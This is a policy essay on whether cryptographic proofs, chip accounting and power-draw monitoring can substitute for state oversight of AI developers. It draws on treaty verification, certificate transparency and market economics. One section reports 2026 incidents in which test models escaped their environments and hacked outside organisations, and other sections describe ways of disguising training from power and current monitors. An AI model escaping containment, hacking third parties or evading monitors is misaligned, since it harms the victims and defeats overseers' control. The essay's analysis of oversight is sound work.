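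Specifying a narrow property may not require any special authority. A hospital and a developer can write the paracetamol limit into a contract, and few patients would object. But a developer that chose the fairness measure for its own painkiller model would be setting the standard by which it is judged. A medical association would know more about addiction but could favour its members, as Svorny argues doctors have done with licensing. Patients could take part in a deliberation and still disagree. If one measure is to bind every hospital, including those that would have chosen another, someone needs the power to impose it, and the patients it leaves in pain need somewhere to challenge it.

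## Models and uses that are never submitted for proof

The third premise, coverage, is that proofs reach every relevant system and use. Even if everyone agreed on what a proof should show, proofs would cover only the systems that somebody had submitted. The hospital's proof could not rule out a second version of the model, and proofs of submitted systems likewise cannot reveal an undeclared training run or a model that only the developer's own staff use.

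### True declarations and complete declarations

Suppose a developer declares models A, B and C and proves that each refused every request in a test of help with cyberattacks. Each proof covers only the committed file it starts from, so no calculation on A, B and C can show whether the developer also runs other models. Cryptography can stop a developer from secretly removing a model from a published list, but it cannot make the developer list every model it runs.

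*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes developers who check systems they control from outsiders who check systems someone else runs. A developer can search its own machines for a forgotten model, but an outsider sees only what the developer shows, unless it can measure something the developer cannot easily hide.

To check that nothing has been left undeclared, an outsider needs an independent total that the declared items should add up to. For example, an accountant looking for unrecorded sales compares a shop's receipts with the stock that has left its warehouse. In AI, the best equivalent of the stock is computing hardware, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips.

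### Accounting for chips and computing time

A count of advanced chips could start with the sales records of the few companies that make them. Inspectors would then compare those records with the chips they find in data centres, and the developer would have to account for how it used each chip's time.

A small gap in a developer's account of its chip use could hide a substantial training run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and declares 150,000 for customers' requests, 60,000 for training and 20,000 for repairs and idle time. The remaining 10,000 chip-hours are only 4% of the total, but over 90 days they add up to 900,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly four times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

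The developer could also close the gap with a false entry, for example by recording training as work for customers. Re-running a sample of the jobs would help expose this. The developer commits to the program, inputs and results of every job as it runs. A verifier later picks some jobs at random and repeats them on a machine it trusts. If the results differ from the committed ones, the entry may be false. Like the random checks on a model's answers, this works much better against frequent cheating than against a single false entry.

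Chip accounting is better at finding large training runs than at finding other activities. Modifying an existing model takes far less computation than training a new one. Letting a few employees use an unreleased model takes even less, and could be too little to distinguish from ordinary error in the accounts.

### Monitoring electricity

A site's electricity use can reveal undeclared AI training without relying on the developer's records. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, exchange results and start again, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations of sites whose operators claimed only to be answering users' requests, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm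 rate, using a meter that took at least two readings a second.

They also tested eight ways of disguising training, and only one worked. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computation with this disguise to get an equally good model.

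If these results hold in real data centres, hiding a large run at a metered site would be risky and expensive. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. At that rate, monitoring 100 sites every day would produce about 37 false alarms a year, and someone would need permission to enter the site and investigate each one. Meters at declared sites also provide no information about undeclared sites.

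*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that measures the current flowing into a single chip, compares the pattern with examples of the declared work, and flags anything unusual. With clean examples, it flagged all the undisguised training in its development tests. But if the examples included training, the monitor could stop flagging training without any sign of a fault. If they left out a legitimate kind of work, it could raise false alarms. Someone therefore has to check that the examples are complete and contain only the declared work before relying on the monitor.

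Inspectors can confirm that the meters are working and that nobody has added machines. But *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations. Employees may know more, such as the name of a secret project or the address of a second site. They can be mistaken or dishonest, and a company can limit a secret to a few people. Still, an informant can reveal a model that appears in no declared record, which none of the proofs can do.

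This research field is small but growing. Naci Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, held in May, covered trustworthy evidence about AI systems more generally and drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. They discussed physical sensors and re-running computations as well as cryptography.

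### The Oxford report on AI treaties

The fullest study of how governments could check each other's AI systems is *Verification for International AI Governance*, which Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in July 2025. They made four pessimistic assumptions, so that their proposals would still work if conditions became difficult:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
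- Better algorithms may quickly reduce the computation that a powerful model needs.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Their first finding is that many agreements look verifiable without speculative technology, although some would need large investments. The second is that technical and political barriers make some activities very hard to verify, especially the behaviour of AI in weapons and other mobile devices. The third is that research and policy in the near term can make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify. They rate the main kinds of agreement as follows:

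| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
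| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues propose regulating data centres by having each state's machines produce commitments to the models, code and data they use. The states would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. When one state wanted to check a computation, the other would send the hidden files there. The neutral machines would confirm that the files matched the earlier commitments and run the first state's secret tests on them, and only the results would leave the building.

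The commitments could come from attestation features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network that record all traffic. Harack and colleagues prefer new network devices to new features on the chips. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and new chips would take several years to become common. Older factories could make simpler devices under joint supervision, and states might design and install them in as little as several months. But Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of using such devices at scale are still uncertain, and they expect a complete system to take a few years.

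The neutral data centre would check the computations that a state had committed to. Harack and colleagues rely on satellite images, records of power and chip purchases, and spying to find undeclared sites. This is the weakest part of the scheme under their own first assumption. A satellite can easily spot a huge data centre with its own power station, but if a state could train a model across many small sites, they would be much harder to spot. The most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty that exempted them would leave another gap.

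### Why treaties are the strongest case for verification

Inside a country, a regulator can search a company's premises and a court can punish its directors for lying, but no higher authority can make the United States or China open its records to the other. Neither country would want the other's inspectors to read its military secrets, so a method that could show compliance without revealing them might make an agreement possible. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of nuclear missiles. The treaty became possible partly because new ways of checking missiles had widened the political options.

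Even so, states would have to negotiate the rules, admit the equipment to their data centres and decide what to do about a violation. The missile treaty shows how hard the last step can be. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the two countries argued until the United States withdrew in 2019, ending the treaty. Harack and colleagues also say that without political will, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable".

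Treaty verification is the best use of the technology, but it does not support the strong replacement claim. It partly makes up for the absence of a world government, but it still relies on national governments to grant access and respond to violations.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official laboratory test but polluted heavily on the road. Regulators did not find the problem. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board.

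The researchers published their measurements in May 2014 but could not make Volkswagen explain them, whereas the California board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency could. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled the cars for a software update. The board tested the updated cars and found that they still broke the limit. The two regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested.

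About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three crimes there and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. Also in 2017, the European Union began to require road tests for new models, so official tests now cover some of the driving they used to miss.

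Exposing the fraud took both private measurement and public authority. The official test had missed it for about six years, and the researchers' evidence led to a confession only because regulators could keep new cars off the market. It also helped that anyone can drive a car on a public road and measure its exhaust. Outsiders usually need permission to measure anything about an unreleased AI model, because it runs inside a private building.

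### AI models that got out of their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when AI agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face detected the breach and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

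The other cases came to light in different ways:

- *Anthropic* announced on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find these incidents, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, as the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) points out.
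- *Meta's* case appeared in The Information, a news site, which cited people familiar with the matter (Reuters, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*). Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, as Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).
- *Google* later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in tests in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

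The public learned of these incidents from a victim, people who spoke to a journalist, and the companies themselves. Neither a cryptographic proof nor a government inspection revealed any of them.

Most of the proofs in earlier sections would not have covered the OpenAI case. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the breach was mainly carried out by a research model for internal use only. No customer received that model, so a scheme that matches customers' answers to an audited model would not have covered it. A proof of inference could have shown investigators afterwards which model produced the recorded actions. Attestation could have shown that the test environment was running the declared software, but not that the software would keep the model from getting out.

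An outside monitor of the network would have been more useful, because it could have recorded connections that should not have existed. But OpenAI already had such warnings. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the company's teams saw models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. More detection would have helped only if the warning had gone to someone able and willing to stop the test.

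### What the authorities did

Arnold and Llerena conclude that US state laws on reporting AI incidents arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach. A Senate letter from August, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

The European Union had stronger powers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the OpenAI breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI also informed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for the most powerful models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and requested more information.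 The European Commission says its panel of scientific experts held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission itself says only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

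The law may not apply, because the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If the lawyers are right, an internal model could fall outside the law just as it falls outside a proof scheme for products on sale. Legislators can close that gap by changing the law, and Arnold and Llerena want them to focus on models that are not yet public.

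The official response has been slow. More than four months after the first disclosure, no formal investigation had opened. But the AI Office could decide that the companies' first answers were inadequate and ask for better ones.

### Reporting rules also miss what companies hide

Supporters of technical verification can reasonably object that a company willing to keep a model out of a proof scheme will also leave it out of a mandatory report. A reporting duty does not detect anything by itself, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic found its incidents only when it searched its records.

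Reporting rules and technical monitoring expose omissions in different ways. A legal duty to report makes failing to report an offence. An employee who knows about a missing model then has a violation to report, and investigators can compare a victim's complaint with what the company told them. In a voluntary proof scheme, leaving out a model breaks no rule. Technical monitoring can find an omission even if nobody complains, but only if the hidden activity leaves a measurable trace. Power meters like those Kimpson and colleagues propose would probably have missed the 2026 incidents, because the meters detect training and the incidents happened while companies were testing models.

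Technical verification and government oversight deter hidden training best when combined. Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $20 billion and could gain $200 million from an undeclared training run. A fine of 3% of sales would be $600 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected fine is only $60 million, less than the gain from hiding the run. If power meters raise the chance to 87%, the expected fine is $522 million, which exceeds the gain. Without the fine, discovery might bring the developer little more than embarrassment. The meters also have to be installed before the run starts, and a developer that plans to hide a run has little reason to install them voluntarily.

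## Whether markets would demand proofs and punish their absence

A developer that plans to cheat will not volunteer for monitoring unless customers refuse to buy from developers that go unmonitored. The fourth premise, uptake, holds that developers will supply proofs without compulsion, so it depends on this kind of pressure. The fifth, consequence, holds that a failed or missing proof will lead to correction without state action. Economists have a precise argument for the fourth premise, and website security is a good precedent for the fifth.

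### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose many developers sell medical models whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a hospital values a model of quality 70 at $70 per licence. Each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free, but nobody can prove a false figure. Hospitals cannot distinguish between the developers that provide no proof, so they offer each of them the average value of that group's models.

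If no developer proves its model's quality, the average quality is 50 and hospitals offer $50. The developer with the best model can get $100 by proving its quality, and every other developer with a model above 50 gains by doing the same. The models left unproven range from 0 to 50, so hospitals cut their offer to $25. Developers with models between 25 and 50 now gain by proving their quality too, which brings the offer down to $12.50. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst model has no reason to prove its quality.

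If a proof costs $10, at first only developers with models of quality above 60 gain by supplying one, because the proof must raise the price by more than it costs. The unproven models then average 30, so developers with models above 40 supply proofs too, then those above 30, then those above 25. The process stops at 20. A developer with a model of quality 20 would keep $10 after paying for a proof, and would also get $10 without one, because unproven models now average 10. Developers with models below 20 therefore don't supply proofs.

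In this example, the cut-off is always twice the cost of the proof. At a cost of $30, the bottom 60% of developers offer no proof, and at $50 nobody does. The fall in the price of proofs during 2026 therefore strengthens the case that developers would adopt them, at least for occasional tests. Proving every answer would still leave most developers below the cut-off.

### When silence is cheap

Hospitals will think badly of a silent developer only if they know it could have produced a proof. In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, worked out what happens when they do not know this. Suppose half the developers, good and bad alike, cannot produce a proof, and hospitals cannot tell which half. A silent developer may then be hiding a poor result or may have nothing to show. The average quality of the silent group is about 41, so a developer that could prove a quality of 35 stays silent and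 sells at $41, even if the proof is free.

As of late 2026, nobody has yet produced proofs for a leading closed model's answers at the lengths customers use, so a hospital that receives no proof can infer little about the developer from its absence. If proofs become routine, developers will find it harder to excuse not providing them.

Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing, and they often do not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player see a secret number and choose whether to reveal it to another, who then guessed it. Players usually revealed high numbers and hid low ones, but the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Alan Mathios found something similar in a 2000 study of salad dressings sold in supermarkets. Before American law required fat labels, nearly all low-fat dressings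 carried one and many fattier dressings did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once the labels became compulsory, so some shoppers evidently had not understood what a missing label meant. A hospital buying an AI system should be more suspicious than a shopper choosing a salad dressing, but the AI system is also harder to judge.

### Harm to people who are not customers

A larger problem would remain even if every buyer reasoned perfectly, because buyers pay for their own safety and much of the harm from AI may fall on people who did not buy it.

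Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that makes its model much harder to use for cyberattacks, and on proofs that the safeguard is running. This would save the developer's customers $500,000 a year in expected losses and everyone else $5 million, which together is more than it costs. But customers acting in their own interest would pay at most $500,000 more a year for the safer model, so the developer would lose at least $1.5 million a year by adding the safeguard.

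Unravelling does not help here, because customers already have all the information they need and can still choose the cheaper model. Proof that the safeguard was missing would make the model more attractive to a customer who wanted to attack someone.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a victim may have little power as a customer. OpenAI was testing a model it did not sell, so Hugging Face could not have punished the company by refusing to buy the model. The dispute went to court instead. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law on access to computers.

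Companies do have other reasons to care about people who aren't their customers. Their staff may object to a dangerous product, investors may fear a scandal, and some customers will pay more for a product that doesn't harm others. The Straits Times cites a poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But people with this worry can keep using the same chatbot. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the best example of voluntary uptake so far, protects the privacy of Apple's own customers, which is the kind of safety buyers do pay for.

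### What developers disclose voluntarily

If unravelling were already happening, developers would be competing to reveal more about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company states how much computation it used in training. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in the 2024 edition and 37 in the 2023 edition.

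The drop probably overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had updated the indicators and made several of them stricter. But some companies did stop publishing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* highlights Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31.

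The spread of scores counts against the unravelling argument more than the average does. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. If buyers treated silence as a bad sign, companies at the bottom should have felt pressure to catch up. Wan and colleagues conclude instead that each company's score mostly reflects how much it cares about transparency. All five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, landed in the middle. They attribute this to big companies wanting to avoid an embarrassing rank but gaining little from a high one. On many of the most opaque topics, they do not expect market forces to bring improvement.

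The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which gives some support to the case for the market. Business customers negotiate contracts and can ask difficult questions before signing, and a hospital is more like them than like an individual using a chatbot. However, companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored higher, so some of the difference may reflect effort.

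The index measures ordinary disclosure, so it is an imperfect guide to how developers would treat cryptographic proofs. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which a hospital would want to know before trusting a score. Developers that withhold this information to protect their data might be glad to prove the extent of the overlap without showing the data, but those hiding an embarrassing result would have no more reason to disclose it.

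Public promises have a somewhat better record. In July 2023, leading AI companies made several pledges to the Biden administration, including to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous uses. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied the pledges about particular models only to models more powerful than any yet released. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their publicly disclosed conduct matched the pledges. The average was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked highest, each scoring at least 60%.

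The companies scored worst on their pledge to protect their models' weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Since the scores are based on public information, a company may have guarded its weights well and said nothing about it. Outsiders cannot tell, partly because the pledges were vague and, as the study points out, nobody created a mechanism to monitor them. The high scores also don't show that the pledges caused the good conduct, since the leading companies may have planned most of it anyway.

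### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a successor to these pledges with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Microsoft, Amazon and Apple did not sign. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

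The signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed on the first dates, which appear in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Elon Musk had signed for xAI, but the White House now lists SpaceX in its place.

| Layer | Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
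| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he said AI companies should police themselves. American consumer-protection authorities might penalize a company that broke its word if they treated that as deception, but the penalty would then come from the state.

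Even the participants disagree about what they signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

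The accord is better designed than the 2023 pledges because it sets dates and assigns the checking to named groups. Meeting the December deadlines will show only that rich companies can hire auditors and form teams. An auditor publishing a finding against its own client, or a company delaying a profitable model because of such a finding, would be stronger evidence. If Microsoft or Amazon adopted the same controls because customers asked for them, that would directly support the premise that market demand drives uptake.

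An internal team may not be enough. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the breaches. The accord lets each company decide how much power its team has to stop the work.

The accord's published text does not mention cryptographic proofs or attested hardware, so it does not commit signatories to supplying them. Some signatories have worked on the technology separately. Anthropic built FlashProve and has committed to a prototype that signs a model's outputs, and Google put one of its models into the double-blind test. Either company could offer customers proofs as a regular service. The auditors could ask for proofs, but the companies choose the auditors, and it is hard to determine who is fit to audit a developer.

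### How browser makers disciplined certificate issuers

Website security is the best precedent for correction without the state. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. A company called a certificate authority signs it, and the browser accepts signatures from authorities that its maker trusts. Any of these authorities can sign a certificate for any address, so one careless or dishonest authority endangers every site.

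In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for weeks and had not disclosed it. Browser makers removed it from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt within a month.

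Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which they published as a standard in 2013. It works in four steps:

1. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs run by several organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without these promises.
4. Anyone can search the logs, so the owner of a web address can look for certificates it never requested.

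The logs link their entries with hashes, so an operator that deleted or altered an entry would leave evidence. Apple later borrowed the idea for Private Cloud Compute's public log.

In September 2015 Google checked the logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and it reported 23 improper certificates. Google found more after a few minutes of searching, and Symantec then admitted to 164 others for registered addresses and 2,458 for unregistered ones. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found still more. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. It announced that its browser, Chrome, would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec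 sold the business later that year, and Chrome stopped trusting the last of the certificates in late 2018.

Symantec protested that Google was exaggerating, that the true number of faulty certificates was 127, and that no consumer had suffered harm. No court ruled on the dispute. In 2024 Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stopped accepting new certificates from another large authority, Entrust, after Entrust repeatedly broke the industry's rules. Entrust soon sold its public certificate business too.

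This is accountability in Bovens's sense. The certificate authorities had to explain themselves on public forums, the browser makers questioned and judged their answers, and two large companies were forced out of the business as a result. Technical evidence started the process, and no government official was needed to complete it. The case counts against the view that only governments can discipline powerful companies.

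The history of certificate logs supports the premise that missing proofs would be punished better than the premise that customers would demand them. Certificate authorities adopted the logs because Chrome required them, not because their customers asked. Chrome required logging for one class of certificate in 2015 and for all new ones in 2018, and an authority that refused would have lost its business. Google, which makes Chrome, has most of the browser market and also runs its own certificate authority, so people who worry about officials with too much discretion might reasonably worry about Google too. In a way, the European Union did, since a 2024 law requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that European governments supervise.

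### Odometers and the law against tampering

In their IFP essay, Ammann and Dalrymple instead compare the AI market to the used-car market before odometers. They argue that the used-car market thrived once sellers could show how far a car had been driven.

The comparison with odometers is apt, including in a respect they do not discuss. A car's owner controls the odometer and can gain thousands of dollars by turning it back. The United States made this a federal offence in 1972. American law also requires sellers to state a car's mileage in writing, lets a cheated buyer sue for three times the loss, and allows up to three years in prison for deliberate fraud.

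Odometer fraud still happens. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for road safety, estimates that more than 450,000 cars a year are sold with false odometer readings, which costs American buyers over $1 billion, or roughly $2,200 a car. The estimate dates from a 2002 study, when Americans bought about 40 million used cars a year, so about one sale in ninety involved a false reading. The fraud is serious but limited, and odometers remain useful.

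Buyers could not easily have punished odometer fraud by themselves. A dishonest dealer may sell a car across state lines through an auction and never meet the eventual buyer. The buyer cannot see the fraud, and by the time it is discovered the dealer may be trading under another name. Much of the evidence comes from state title records, which show a car's mileage at each earlier sale. Private firms now sell these histories to buyers, but they depend heavily on records that the law requires people to create.

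An AI developer with its own data centre resembles a car owner more than a certificate authority, because it controls the device that records its activity, as a car owner controls the odometer. The developer has more reputation to lose than a crooked car dealer, so exposure would hurt it more. But someone would have to discover the deception, and a chip that underreported training would have no previous owners whose records could reveal the discrepancy.

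### The DAO and a rule nobody wanted to keep

Blockchain projects have gone further than certificates or odometers in trying to enforce consequences through technology. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, runs programs called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Thousands of computers run each program and check one another's results, so anyone can verify that the program did what its code required.

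In spring 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into a smart contract called The DAO. It was meant to be an investment fund without managers, in which members would vote on projects. Its terms said that the code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

The code was flawed because it sent a withdrawal before updating the member's balance. If a member with 100 ether was itself a program, it could respond to the payment by immediately requesting another withdrawal. The contract still showed a balance of 100, so it paid another 100, and this could repeat many times before the contract set the balance to zero. On 17 June 2016 someone used this method to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that this was not theft, because the code allowed it.

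Every computer on the network could confirm that the contract had run correctly. A proof of execution would have been valid and would have supported the attacker. Ethereum's developers and most of its users still decided that the result was wrong. They had time to act because the contract's rules kept the attacker from moving the ether for several weeks. On 20 July they switched to a new version of the blockchain that moved the ether to a contract where members could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change on principle and continued the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

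Supporters of private correction can also cite this episode, because the victims recovered their money without a court and faster than in most lawsuits. But the remedy depended on how many people the loss affected. In November 2017 a user accidentally triggered a flaw in another contract and froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to several hundred wallets. The ether was then worth more than $150 million, far more in dollars than the DAO attacker took. The victims asked for a similar rescue, but most of those who voted on it in April 2018 opposed it, and the money stayed frozen. A community of this kind may give justice to large groups of insiders, but it has no duty to hear anyone else.

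### Who could exclude an AI developer

Private enforcement worked for web certificates because of conditions that AI would have to reproduce. A handful of browser makers decide which certificates almost everyone accepts. A certificate for google.com that Google never requested is plainly a fault, with no benefits to weigh against it. Excluding a certificate authority also causes little disruption, since websites can get replacement certificates within hours, often for free. And false certificates harm the browser makers' own users, which gave those companies a reason to act.

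*Cloud providers* come closest to the browser makers in number. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power that AI companies use, and any of them could set its machines to check automatically for a valid attestation and refuse to run a model without one. But Google sells models of its own, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A provider that cut off one of these developers would lose a huge customer and damage its own investment. The largest developers are also building their own data centres, where no cloud provider could stop them from running a model.

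Nvidia has a stronger position in some ways, because most developers need its chips, but it has little say over how a chip is used after selling it. Guarantee processors would change that if Nvidia held the update key. However, Nvidia's revenue depends on the same developers it would have to discipline.

*Insurers* have a good record of supporting safety testing. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods, began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers. They had to pay for fires caused by bad wiring, whoever was at fault, so they wanted wiring to be safer. An AI developer's insurer, by contrast, pays for harm to third parties only if the developer is legally liable, so its interest in the developer's safety depends on what courts will enforce. Hugging Face's insurer might bear the cost of a breach directly, but it has no contract with OpenAI, so it cannot raise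 OpenAI's premium.

Insurers also need a history of losses to set a price, and where they lack one, they may stop offering cover. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A developer that loses its cover has a stronger reason to be careful, but nobody then checks whether it takes care.

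*Large customers* could do more, at least for themselves. A group of 200 hospitals could write into its contract that the developer must attest every model it serves, and that payment stops if a hash fails to match the tested version. A mismatch is nearly as clear a fault as an unrequested certificate. The hospitals would still have to keep a second model tested and ready, because their threat to leave would not be credible if leaving would shut down their prescribing software. The contract could then make it unnecessary for a regulator to check that the served model matches the tested one. But it would not give the hospitals a reason to cancel a useful service because the same model had helped somebody attack a power company.

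A government is the customer most likely to care about what happens to the power company. Without passing a general regulation, it could influence developers that want its business by refusing to buy any model that lacks specified proofs. Officials would then choose which proofs to require and which developers to exclude, with much the same discretion that Anthropic is contesting in its case against the Pentagon.

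## Mandatory disclosure: what it obtains and where it fails

A legal duty to disclose binds even developers that don't want the government's business, which a government can't influence by setting conditions as a customer. California's legislature gave this reason when it passed a disclosure law in 2025. It found that the major developers had already begun publishing safety plans voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". A common duty also makes companies easier to compare, because each has to address the same topics.

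Disclosure can also cover matters that no proof can. A developer can prove that its model got a certain score on a drug-dose test, but a hospital may want to know why the developer considered that score good enough. Only people can explain what went wrong in an accident or how they plan to respond if someone steals the model's weights.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a "frontier model", meaning one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes operations used for later modifications, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would qualify if its developer used another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. Most of the duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

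A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models. This last requirement covers internal models, while proof schemes that match customers' answers to an audited file do not.

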